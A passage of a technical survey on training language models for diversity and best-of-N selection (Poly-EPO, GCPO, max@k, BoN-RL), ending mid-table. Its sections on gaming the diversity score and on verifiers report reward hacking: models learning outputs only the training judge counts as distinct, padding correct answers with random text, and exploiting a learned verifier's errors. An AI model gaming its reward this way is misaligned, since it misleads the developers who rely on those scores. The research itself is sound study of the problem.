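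Token smoothing needs no list of problems and no copy of the starting model. But it doesn't distinguish between sharing reinforcement across "thus" and "so", which preserves only wording, and sharing it across "substitute" and "differentiate", which may preserve a method. It can also reinforce a token that would have led to a wrong answer, since the model never tried the continuation.

### Diverse supervised traces

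Developers can also give the model more variety before reinforcement learning begins. They often fine-tune a model on worked solutions first, and usually have more correct solutions than they can use. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether the choice of solutions matters. They used fixed rules to label the steps in each solution, then turned the frequency, order and transitions of those steps into a numerical fingerprint. From the same pool, they selected two sets of equal size, one with widely spread fingerprints and one with similar fingerprints. They fine-tuned a model on each set and then gave both models the same reinforcement learning.

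On puzzle types that were absent from the supervised data, the diverse set raised OLMo3-7B's pass@8 by 16.9 points. With eight attempts per question, the diverse model solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed and missed 53 that the other solved, so variety in the supervised stage added coverage with few losses. The diverse selection still led by 3.4 to 6.2 points of pass@8, averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks, when a single model had written every solution, so the benefit did not depend on mixing several teachers.

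The main result looks larger than a developer should expect because the comparison set was deliberately narrow. On three public collections of solutions, the average score improved by between 1.2% and 10.8% in relative terms over random selection and four other selection rules. The fingerprint may also pick up some differences in wording. After reinforcement learning, correct answers from the diverse models varied about 15% more in their word pairs.

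In this setting, varying the solutions helped more than varying the problems. For a 4-billion-parameter model, drawing the supervised solutions from twelve teachers instead of one added about 18 points of pass@64 on held-out puzzles. Increasing the puzzle types from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point with twelve teachers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety helps because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, the diverse model produced such groups on 35 of 64 mathematics prompts (54.7%) and the similar model on 30 (46.9%), although the diverse model's average accuracy was slightly lower. The explanation fits the earlier analysis of where the training signal comes from, but a difference of five prompts does little to confirm it.

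## Rewarding a set of candidates for its variety

Developers can also reward variety directly. Variety is a property of a set of samples, so the reward has to apply to the whole set, and the training algorithm has to divide the credit among the samples.

Spreading the samples lowered pass@1 in the two-answer problem, but variety does not always lower it. Suppose there are two methods for a type of problem. On each problem, one of them works 80% of the time and the other 20%, and nobody can tell in advance which is better. A model that always uses the same method solves 79% of problems within four samples. A model that picks a method at random for each sample solves 94%, although both models have a pass@1 of 50%.

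Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this idea on mathematics problems in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026). They prompted three models to follow particular approaches, then built candidate sets of equal size that covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches did better on pass@k, best-of-N and majority voting. Training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

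### Dividing the credit for a set

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of training "set reinforcement learning". The reward is a function f of n samples that cannot be reduced to a fixed reward for each sample. Pass@k meets this condition because the value of a correct sample depends on whether the others failed. The average reward of a set does not meet it, and maximising that average is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

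Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, give a recipe for language models. For each prompt, the algorithm draws a pool of N samples, forms subsets of size n, and scores each subset G with f. It subtracts the average score $\bar f$ of all the subsets, and gives each sample y the average result for the subsets that contain it:

$$A(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(y)|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}(y)} \big(f(G)-\bar f\big),$$

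where $\mathcal{G}(y)$ is the collection of subsets containing y. This is the marginal set advantage, and it replaces the usual advantage in GRPO or a similar algorithm. With pass@k as the score, the result matches Walder and Karkhanis's subset formula apart from the scale and the baseline. But f can be anything, including how well a trained aggregator does with the set, as in *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026).

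Poly-EPO uses a polychromic objective, which multiplies the average reward by a diversity score d:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\right)\cdot d(y_1,\dots,y_n), \qquad d = \frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{n}.$$

Suppose we form subsets of two from four samples. Samples A and B are correct and use algebra, C is correct and uses geometry, and D is wrong and uses a third method.

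| Pair | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average score is 0.667. The three pairs containing A also average 0.667, as do the three containing B, so A and B each get an advantage of zero. The pairs containing C average 0.833, so C's advantage is +0.167, and those containing D average 0.5, so D's is −0.167. Subtracting the group average from ordinary rewards would instead give A, B and C +0.25 each and D −0.75. The polychromic objective reinforces only C, the correct answer with the less common method.

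### Why the objective is a product

Four wrong answers that use four different methods have an average reward of zero, so their polychromic score is zero too. If the objective added a diversity bonus to the reward instead, the same set would score well on variety alone. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which introduces DIVER, notes that variety is much easier than correctness on hard problems. DIVER adds its bonus to the reward, so it caps the bonus and reduces its weight during training.

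Multiplying the fraction of correct answers by the fraction of distinct methods can still reward a wrong answer for appearing alongside correct ones. Poly-EPO draws eight samples and scores them in subsets of four. Suppose seven samples are correct and use the same method, while the eighth is wrong and uses a different one. A subset of four correct answers scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and a subset that includes the wrong answer scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. The wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.0625 and each correct answer gets about −0.009, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

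Orney and colleagues consider such credit a benefit, because a promising method may fail the first few times a model tries it. They show that under pass@k the marginal advantage of a wrong answer is never positive. But in the example the model is already right seven times out of eight, so a developer who returns a single unchecked answer would lose accuracy.

Hamid and colleagues prove that, in one-step problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the polychromic objective stops training from collapsing onto one correct answer once that answer is probable enough. They tested the objective on small networks that move through simulated rooms, and counted two attempts as different if they visited different sets of rooms. Networks trained with it picked up a named object in 63.2% of attempts, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative, a standard policy gradient with a bonus for rarely tried actions.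 The two methods were about equal at following a sequence of instructions (47.0% and 47.8%).

### Poly-EPO on mathematics

Counting strategies in written solutions takes more judgement than counting rooms. Poly-EPO gives all eight answers to a second language model, the judge, which groups them by overall strategy and by the techniques used at key steps. The judge is told to ignore wording and final answers, so an arithmetic slip does not count as a new strategy. One call to the judge per prompt is enough, because the algorithm can then score all 70 subsets by counting groups.

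During training, the model sometimes produced gibberish or bare guesses, which could be mistaken for new strategies. The judge puts these in a special group that is excluded from the diversity score.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge, and tested it on six other benchmarks. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that added a bonus for answers in small groups, using the same judge. The untrained model overtook both GRPO versions with as few as 32 samples. Poly-EPO's pass@k rose faster as k increased, with gains of up to 20%. They plot these results as curves and claim this faster rise, not a higher pass@1.

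The winning answer in a majority vote received a smaller share of the votes under Poly-EPO than under either alternative. With more samples, the vote was still at least as accurate, so the extra variety was not just noise.

The GRPO version with a bonus is a more useful comparison than plain GRPO, because it suggests that how reward and diversity are combined matters, not just the judge. Plain GRPO also differed from Poly-EPO in a way unrelated to variety, because it divided each answer's loss by that answer's length, while Poly-EPO divided by a fixed maximum length.

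The number of strategies among correct answers fell during GRPO training, stayed about the same when the bonus was added, and rose with Poly-EPO. This evidence is weaker than the pass@k results because the same judge counted the strategies and supplied the reward.

On two artificial tasks with unlimited correct solutions, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many distinct solutions as GRPO. One task was to find any pair (x, y) that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. Each new pair counted as distinct, so trying x = 2 after x = 1 counted even though it uses essentially the same strategy.

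### Gaming the diversity score

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to exploit its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with a bonus for correct answers that the judge, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, placed in small groups. After training, GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, also counted the approaches. Its judgements matched human labels on 85% of solution pairs.

The table shows pass@1 on OlympiadBench and the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem, according to each judge.

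| Training | Pass@1 | Approaches, training judge | Approaches, independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| With the judge's bonus | 29.7% | 1.66 | 1.43 |

Rewarding variety left the model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did, by the independent judge's count. Two other versions of the bonus had the same effect. The training judge's count declined much less, which suggests that the model learned to write solutions that only this judge counted as different. The bonus was added to the reward instead of multiplying it, so the result does not show that Poly-EPO fails in the same way, but it does mean that Poly-EPO's strategy counts need checking by an independent judge.

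Measures without a judge have their own weaknesses. Lee and colleagues found that when DIVER rewarded differences in text, 81% of the later gain in text variety came from solutions that shared an approach. The number of approaches fell to 1.52, lower than with GRPO. Rewarding different equations produced slightly more approaches than GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter model (1.88) but fewer on a 7-billion-parameter one (1.57 against 1.76).

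*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a cruder trick. On GSM8K, where the checker graded only the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add random text to make its responses look different. When the researchers scaled the diversity score by how closely each response resembled the question, the model switched to adding irrelevant text that resembled the question. Multiplying the diversity score by the average reward would not prevent this, since every answer is correct. The problem disappeared when a reward model graded the whole response.

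### Giving credit only to correct answers

Other methods limit the diversity reward to correct answers. *ExTra* (2026), for example, gives them a bonus for novelty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the bonus alone raised pass@1 by 4.0 points and pass@16 by 4.2 points over GRPO, averaged across six benchmarks. The full method, which also regenerates answers from partial ones, raised pass@1 from 47.1% to 52.0% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%.

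*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GCPO, which keeps the total reward of a group fixed and redistributes it among the correct answers. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the value of a set of answers grows with the volume spanned by its correct answers' vectors. In the simplest version, m completely different correct answers have a combined value of m log 2, while m identical ones have a combined value of only log(1 + m).

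Each answer's share is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds when the answers join the set in a random order. In the four-sample example, if algebra and geometry count as completely different, A and B each get a reward of 0.92, C gets 1.16 and D gets 0. Rewarding each answer only for what the set loses without it would give A and B too little, because either can take the other's place.

GCPO never rewards a wrong answer for being different. On Qwen3-4B, it averaged 46.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, scored mostly by single-attempt accuracy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged 8.0 points less. But GCPO measures difference using vectors from a general text encoder, and Lee and colleagues found that this kind of measure easily counts new wording as a new approach.

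### Repeated programs in code generation

Pass@k training does not reward variety, but it might preserve some. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) checked this by comparing programs with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that is much less sensitive to renamed variables and changed formatting than a text comparison is. The paper's diversity score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of programs for the same problem.

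They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on three sets of programming problems and drew 200 programs per test problem. Compared with the untrained model, ordinary RLVR lowered diversity on 57% of problems and raised it on 36%. Tang and colleagues' version of pass@k training raised diversity on 67%, and Walder and Karkhanis's version raised it on 60%.

Wrong programs could account for that increase, so Le Bronnec and colleagues also measured diversity among the correct ones. Correct programs were less alike after Tang and colleagues' method than after ordinary RLVR in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and Walder and Karkhanis's method had the same effect in eight. Pass@k training therefore usually produces fewer near-copies, but the result depends on the measure. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the effective number of groups of similar correct programs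 was higher after ordinary RLVR (17.4) than after Tang and colleagues' method (10.9).

Le Bronnec and colleagues then added the JPlag diversity of the whole group to the ordinary reward. They credited each program with the diversity the group would lose without it. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on MBPP and TACO, a set of harder competition problems.

| Training | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 | MBPP diversity, correct only | TACO pass@1 | TACO pass@10 | TACO diversity, correct only |
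|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 79.1% | 88.0% | 0.28 | 29.2% | 48.2% | 0.26 |
| Pass@k, Tang and colleagues | 74.5% | 89.5% | 0.48 | 15.8% | 37.7% | 0.38 |
| Pass@k, Walder and Karkhanis | 79.3% | 97.1% | 0.56 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 0.40 |
| RLVR with JPlag reward | 90.0% | 98.5% | 0.92 | 30.3% | 55.5% | 0.62 |

The JPlag reward gave the best pass@10 on both datasets without lowering pass@1. On MBPP it raised pass@1 by 11 points, probably through better exploration. After ordinary RLVR, the model failed to solve 9% of the MBPP problems in 100 attempts, compared with 1% after training with the JPlag reward. Incomplete tests could also explain part of the gain, since a model that tries many different programs has more chances to find an incorrect one that passes.

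The gain at pass@10 holds across repeated runs. Over five runs with Qwen3-4B on TACO, the JPlag reward averaged 46.7%, against 40.8% for ordinary RLVR and 42.3% for Walder and Karkhanis's method, with standard deviations of at most about 1.4 points. But for Olmo3-7B on a third dataset, Code-Contest, Walder and Karkhanis's method had a higher pass@100 than the JPlag reward, 45.0% against 41.2%.

The comparison also somewhat favours the JPlag reward. The researchers tuned its weight for each dataset but fixed k at 10 for the pass@k methods. Tang and colleagues' method also learned from only 10 samples per problem, while the others had 32.

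This reward adds correctness and diversity instead of multiplying them, so a varied group of wrong programs still scores well. When the researchers removed the correctness reward, diversity rose and the programs stopped working. With both rewards in place, they found no sign of the padding seen on GSM8K. JPlag compares only the extracted code, and the length of that code stayed similar across methods, though the programs could still be needlessly roundabout.

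### Entropy bonuses and higher temperature

Le Bronnec and colleagues also compared an entropy bonus with several diversity rewards in shorter runs of Qwen3-4B on MBPP.

| Addition to ordinary RLVR | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 | JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 85.3% | 90.5% | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 74.3% | 82.8% | 87.6% | 0.30 |
| Variety of program vectors | 76.3% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 0.29 |
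| Variety of tokens | 86.5% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 0.46 |
| JPlag diversity | 93.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 0.82 |

The entropy bonus did not help, which agrees with the weak results in the UCPO and ARC-AGI-1 experiments. Rewarding programs for using different tokens produced most of the gain, so the reward can be useful for code without distinguishing between algorithms.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 after ordinary RLVR increased pass@100 from 90.0% to 92.4% and JPlag diversity from 0.30 to 0.42, but lowered pass@1. The model trained with the JPlag reward reached a pass@100 of 99.3% at temperature 1. Raising the temperature requires no extra training, but here it made up only about a quarter of the difference in pass@100 between the two models.

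### Molecules for costly screening

Variety matters for a different reason in drug design. Software predicts the properties of a generator's candidates, and the promising ones then need expensive laboratory tests. If the candidates are near-copies of one molecule, a flaw the software missed can make all of them useless.

In *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) train generators of molecules and proteins with a method called SGRPO. For each task, SGRPO draws several groups of candidates, which together form a supergroup, and compares the groups' diversity. The candidates that contribute most to the diversity of a more diverse group get the most extra credit, while the most redundant candidates in a less diverse group get the largest penalty. SGRPO then takes a weighted sum of this diversity reward and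 each candidate's own predicted usefulness.

Ye and colleagues sampled from each trained model at 10 or 12 settings, with randomness ranging from low to very high, and measured usefulness and diversity on scales from 0 to 1. The table shows how far each model, at its best setting, was from the ideal score of 1 on both scales, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | GRPO with varied mini-batches | SGRPO |
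|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.258 | 0.255 |
| Small molecules for a given protein pocket | 0.746 | 0.670 | 0.676 | 0.380 |
| Proteins | 0.652 | 0.556 | 1.020 | 0.354 |

Each figure is the best over a range of temperatures, so more random sampling could not make up for the variety lost in GRPO training. The loss was greatest for molecules that must fit a given protein pocket, where even the model from before reinforcement learning scored 0.464, higher than GRPO. The entropy bonus helped on two of the three tasks but recovered much less than SGRPO did.

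For small molecules without a target, SGRPO performed about as well as the method that selects varied mini-batches for training, and slightly worse on a second measure. A diversity reward seems to help most when the main reward strongly favours a few kinds of candidate. All the usefulness scores came from software, so laboratory tests are still needed to find out whether the more varied candidates yield more working drugs.

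## Training for a learned verifier or a graded score

Not every selector gives a verdict of right or wrong. A reward model gives each answer a score, and a test suite can report what share of its tests a program passes. If the system returns the highest-scoring candidate, the quantity to maximise is the expected highest reward among k samples,

$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(g(y_1),\dots,g(y_k))\big],$$

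where g(y) is the reward of answer y.

A model with a lower average reward can have a higher max@k. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model always earns a reward of 6 and another averages 5, but the second model's best of two samples averages 7.5. A model that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability behaves like the second one. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it favors the first model even though the second has the higher max@2.

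### Taking risks near a cliff edge

Walder and Karkhanis show how the best policy changes with k in a one-dimensional problem. The model outputs a number x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training can only move the mean. The reward is x² for x between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1, because only one of the k samples has to land below 1.

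For k = 1, the best mean is about 0.86, and 8% of samples go over the edge. For k = 8, the best mean is about 0.97, and 38% go over. Moving the mean from 0.86 to 0.97 lowers the average reward of a single sample from 0.66 to 0.52 but raises the expected best reward among eight samples from 0.91 to 0.94.

Objectives like this are called risk-seeking. The extra risk helps only if the selector can tell which samples failed. If it picked one of the eight at random, the system would score 0.52.

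### Weights from sorted rewards

To estimate max@k from n samples, an algorithm can average the highest reward over all subsets of size k, as with pass@k. Sorting makes this cheap. If the rewards in ascending order are $g_1 \le \dots \le g_n$, sample i is the best member of a subset only when the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 samples below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ such subsets, so the estimate is

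$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,g_i .$$

Suppose four programs pass 20%, 50%, 60% and 100% of their tests, and k = 2. The last program is the better one in three of the six possible pairs, the third in two, the second in one and the first in none. The estimate of max@2 is (3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5)/6, or 0.78. With eight samples and k = 4, the top sample has a weight of 0.5, the next 0.29, and the bottom three zero.

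The gradient estimate uses a value for each sample, and several choices of value keep it unbiased. The table compares these choices for the four programs. The ordinary value is a program's reward minus the group average.

| Tests passed | Ordinary value | Average best score in its pairs | Average improvement | Centred max@2 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.38 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 50% | −0.08 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
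| 60% | +0.03 | 0.73 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| 100% | +0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 | +0.43 |

The third column credits each program with the best score in every pair it belongs to. The worst program gets 0.70, although it never improves a pair. Zhang and colleagues call this "hitchhiking". It is the graded form of the undeserved credit that wrong answers get in pass@k training.

The fourth column removes it by counting only how much a program improves on each of the others. The 60% program beats the 20% one by 0.4 and the 50% one by 0.1, and doesn't improve on the 100% one, so its average improvement is 0.5/3. RSPO (risk-seeking policy optimization) uses this signal, and the estimator in Walder and Karkhanis's experiments is the same apart from a constant factor.

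### Should the values average to zero?

An improvement can't be negative, so every program in the example except the worst gets some reinforcement. Zhang and colleagues consider this helpful, because pushing probabilities down can make training unstable. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* argues instead that a signal with a positive average adds noise to every update for no benefit.

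Subtracting the average improvement of the other samples as a baseline would introduce bias, because those improvements depend partly on the sample's own reward. The paper's method, MaxPO, recomputes them as if the sample were absent. The result is the average best score of the subsets that contain the sample, minus the average best score of the subsets that don't. For the 60% program, this is 0.73 − 0.83, or −0.10. Its score is above the group average, but training with max@2 still makes it less likely because a better program is available.

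In training runs with k = 2, centring cut the estimated gradient variance by 77% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with the uncentred estimator. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 improved by 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive when few samples were drawn at test time. These results favour centring, as does the earlier finding by Decugis and colleagues that reinforcing only successes makes entropy collapse. But the language-model runs only rewarded answers as right or wrong, so the evidence for an advantage with graded rewards comes from the mathematics and small simulations.

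The RSPO experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 16 samples per problem. The version with hitchhiking got worse as k rose from 2 to 8, while RSPO tended to do best when k in training matched the number of samples at test time. To test graded rewards, Zhang and colleagues scored wrong answers 0 and correct ones between 0.5 and 1, with shorter correct solutions scoring higher, and saw much the same pattern. They recommend drawing at least 2k samples per problem. With k = 4, four samples per problem gave the worst results and 32 gave the best.

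### Partial credit for programs

Code is the usual setting for graded rewards. Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on MBPP, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward, and tested them on HumanEval, the Codex benchmark. The table gives percentages, with standard errors below one percentage point.

| Model | Training objective | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | k = 1 | 37.7 | 55.1 | 61.0 |
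| Gemma2-9B | k = 8 | 35.8 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 1 | 67.4 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 8 | 63.6 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

Training for k = 8 raised pass@16 by about 11 points on Gemma and 6.5 on Llama, but lowered the score for a single answer by 2 to 4 points.

Partial credit can also give the model something to learn from when no program passes every test. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on CodeContests competition problems, once with each kind of reward.

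| Reward | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@128 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| Share of tests passed | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| 1 only if all tests pass | 9.2% | 22.7% | 11.7% | 23.0% |

The all-or-nothing reward more than halved pass@1 on CodeContests. RLVR with such a reward usually raises pass@1, so the large drop was probably due to something specific to this run as well as the sparser signal. The graded reward raised pass@1 but still lowered pass@128, so Bagirov and colleagues then trained for max@k.

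Bagirov and colleagues contribute a correction for reused samples. RLVR algorithms often take several steps on one batch, so the later steps learn from samples that a slightly older model produced. The standard correction multiplies each sample's reward by the ratio of the sample's new probability to its old one. For a set of k samples, the correction is the product of k ratios. It differs for every subset, so the exact sum over subsets takes too much computation. Bagirov and colleagues assume that the ratios stay close to 1 and approximate their product as 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. For example, ratios of 1.02 and 0.99 multiply to 1.0098, and the approximation gives 1.01. They report gains of up to 3.7 percentage points in max@k over other methods.

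Training on the share of tests passed can favor a model that solves fewer problems. A model whose programs always pass 90% of the tests has a max@8 of 0.9 and never solves a problem. Another model that writes a fully correct program one time in ten, and otherwise fails every test, has a max@8 of only 0.57, although it solves 57% of problems with eight samples. The share of tests passed is only a proxy for what the developer wants, as is the score from any learned verifier.

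### Keeping the score and the reward apart

Chow and colleagues deal with this by using the verifier's score r to select an answer and the true reward R to grade it. During training, they select the answer with the highest r from N samples, as the system will when people use it, and maximize the expected R of that answer. They can compute R during training because the problems come with answer keys or tests.

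The difficulty is that choosing a maximum is an all-or-nothing step. A small change in the model's weights has no smooth effect on which of N given samples wins, so there is no gradient to follow through the choice. Chow and colleagues therefore replace the selection step with an approximate formula for the distribution of selected answers:

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y|x) \approx \frac{\pi(y|x)\,e^{\lambda_N Q(x,y)}}{Z(x)} .$$

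Here Q(x, y) is the win rate of answer y, the probability that it scores at least as high as another sample from the same model. The constant $\lambda_N$ grows with N, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The approximation is fairly close. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the exact factor as $N Q^{N-1}$ when scores have no ties. For N = 4, best-of-N multiplies the probability of the very best answers by 4 and that of a median answer by 0.5. The approximation multiplies them by about 5.0 and 0.42 if $\lambda_4$ is set so that both distributions have the same KL divergence from the generator.

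The supervised version needs expert answers and a verifier but no true reward. It maximises the probability that best-of-N returns the expert answer, rather than the probability that the model samples it. Each update raises the expert answer's probability and win rate, and lowers both for the answer best-of-N currently selects. Once the selected answers look like the expert ones, the two effects cancel and training stops, even if many samples are still poor.

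The reinforcement learning version needs no expert answers. For each prompt, the model draws N samples, the verifier selects y, and the algorithm compares R(y) with the average reward b of selected answers on that prompt. The gradient is the average of

$$(R(y)-b)\Big(\nabla\log\pi(y) - \lambda_N\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r(y')>r(y)\}\,\nabla\log\pi(y')\big]\Big),$$

where y′ is another sample from the model. If the selected answer is right, the first term makes it more probable, and the second makes answers that would outscore it less probable. If the selected answer is wrong, the signs reverse, so the model gives more probability to answers that would have displaced it. The generator can thus learn to avoid wrong answers that the verifier overrates, even though the verifier itself never changes.

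### Results on Gemma

In December 2024, Chow and colleagues tested several variants on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 12,000 MATH problems for training and 500 for testing. Their learned verifier was a second Gemma model that predicts the probability that an answer is correct. BoN-RL-V uses this verifier to select answers during training. BoN-RL-S selects with the true reward instead, which makes the objective pass@N. BoN-RLB also trains for pass@N, using an exact formula for right-or-wrong rewards, and BoN-RLB(P) is a version that learns only from correct answers.

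| Variant | Measure | Untrained model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoN-RL-V | MATH, best-of-32 with the learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| BoN-RL-V | MATH, single answer | 22% | 26% |
| BoN-RL-S | MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| BoN-RLB(P) | HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH and lowered pass@16 on HumanEval to 59.8%. Using the learned verifier's score as an ordinary reward also did badly, probably because the model learned to exploit the verifier's errors.

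The choice of selector in training made a clear difference. BoN-RL-S and BoN-RLB improved best-of-32 accuracy with the learned verifier, but much less than BoN-RL-V did. BoN-RL-V barely improved pass@N. This makes sense, because a correct answer that the verifier would not select raises pass@N but earns no reward in BoN-RL-V. Such answers were common before training. The untrained model produced a correct answer within 32 samples on 60% of problems, but the verifier selected one on fewer than half of them.

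BoN-RL-V gained about 4 points both with a single answer and with 32, so choosing among 32 samples added roughly 5 points both before and after training. Training through the verifier's choices improved the model's answers, but these figures give no sign that it made the model better at producing candidates for the verifier to choose from.

The results of the pass@N variants depended heavily on the number of training samples per problem. With 16 samples, BoN-RL-S reached a pass@32 of 58% and BoN-RLB 60%, no better than the untrained model. With 32, BoN-RLB did worse than BoN-RL-S, and Chow and colleagues suspect that the very large weights it gives hard problems make it unstable.

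They also measured how the number of samples interacts with temperature. Pass@N always rose with N, and the best temperature rose with it. With the learned verifier, more samples helped at very low temperatures but often hurt at higher ones, where the model produced more strange answers that the verifier overrated. The harm was smaller with the 9-billion-parameter model and verifier. BoN-RL-V also lost less accuracy than the untrained model as the temperature rose, which is some evidence that it learned to avoid answers that mislead the verifier.

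In the supervised experiments, ordinary fine-tuning made the 2-billion-parameter model worse, while best-of-N fine-tuning improved it, with the largest gain at N = 32. The reinforcement learning variants also helped on two mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, and the methods ranked in the same order on the larger model.

These are early results on small models. A 4-point gain on 500 problems is 20 problems, and sampling error is about 2 points for each score. Later work has barely tested the main claim. The max@k experiments described above all select with tests or answer keys, so they don't test training through a learned verifier. Dai and Du present the method in a December 2026 tutorial but add no new experiments, and Dai is one of the method's original authors.

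### Changing the reward to suit the procedure

*InfAlign* (2024), by Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, changes the reward but not the training algorithm. It addresses reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. The objective combines a KL penalty with a win rate, which measures how often the trained model's selected response is better than the original model's when the selection procedure is applied to both.

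The method first calibrates the score by comparing each response with others that the original model gives to the same prompt. A score of 7 may be poor on a prompt where most responses get 8 and excellent where most get 3. The method then transforms the calibrated score to suit the selection procedure, and finally runs ordinary reinforcement learning with the transformed score as the reward.

When the best of several samples is selected, the transformed reward should be steepest near the top. In best-of-4, a response that is better than a fraction q of the model's responses beats all three competitors with probability q³. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile raises that probability from 0.13 to 0.22, while moving from the 90th to the 100th raises it from 0.73 to 1. If the worst sample matters instead, as when an attacker keeps asking until a model gives a harmful answer, the transformed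 reward should be steepest near the bottom.

*InfAlign* reports win rates 3–8% higher than standard methods when both models use the selection procedure. Without the transformation, the method's ordinary win rate was about the same as theirs. Win rates measure preference, so these figures don't show that the selected answers were more often correct.

### Distilling the selected answer

Best-of-N distillation uses much of the same mathematics for a different purpose. It trains the generator so that a single sample resembles the answer best-of-N would have returned. After training, the system no longer needs N samples or a selector.

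The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on selected answers. BOND, which Dai and Du describe, combines this with reinforcement learning by minimising a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the new model and the best-of-N distribution. Minimising the reverse divergence amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the logarithm of the answer's percentile among the original model's samples, and a penalty for moving away from that model. One round can at best match best-of-N from the original model, so BOND can repeat the process from each new model. A related method, WIND, is designed to reach the end point of this repetition directly.

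Distillation can't transfer everything the selector contributes. In the earlier two-answer problem, A is right 60% of the time, and sampling A with probability 0.6 gives a pass@4 of 93%. If the developer trains on the selected answers from many such problems, the new model samples A about 64% of the time, and a single sample is right 53% of the time. The verifier could check the answers to each problem, but the distilled model has only the prompt. Distillation works better where the selector's preferences are predictable, as with a style that people consistently like.

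A distilled model should therefore put most of its probability on good answers, while a model trained for best-of-N can spread its samples over alternatives. Chow and colleagues compared the two approaches with the selector still in use. They fine-tuned separate Gemma models on the best of 16 samples, all 16 samples, samples redrawn in proportion to the verifier's scores, and the majority answer. All four had higher best-of-N accuracy than the untrained model, but none matched BoN-RL-V.

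Distillation saves compute when a system handles many prompts, because the extra sampling happens only during training. But the distilled model has been trained to produce what its verifier scores highly, so a developer who finds a better verifier has to train it again. A system that still selects among candidates at run time can switch verifiers without retraining, although a generator trained for the old verifier may lose some of its advantage.

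## Training the generator and the selector together

Developers can train a generator for a fixed selector, or they can train the selector too. If they train the selector, they must decide which model's samples it learns from and whether the generator keeps training at the same time. There are three common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the selector learns from | What the generator learns from | What goes out of date |
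|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verifier | Labelled samples from a finished generator | Nothing further | The verifier, once the generator changes |
| Joint training, separate rewards | The generator's latest samples | The correctness of its own answers | Little during training, because the samples are fresh |
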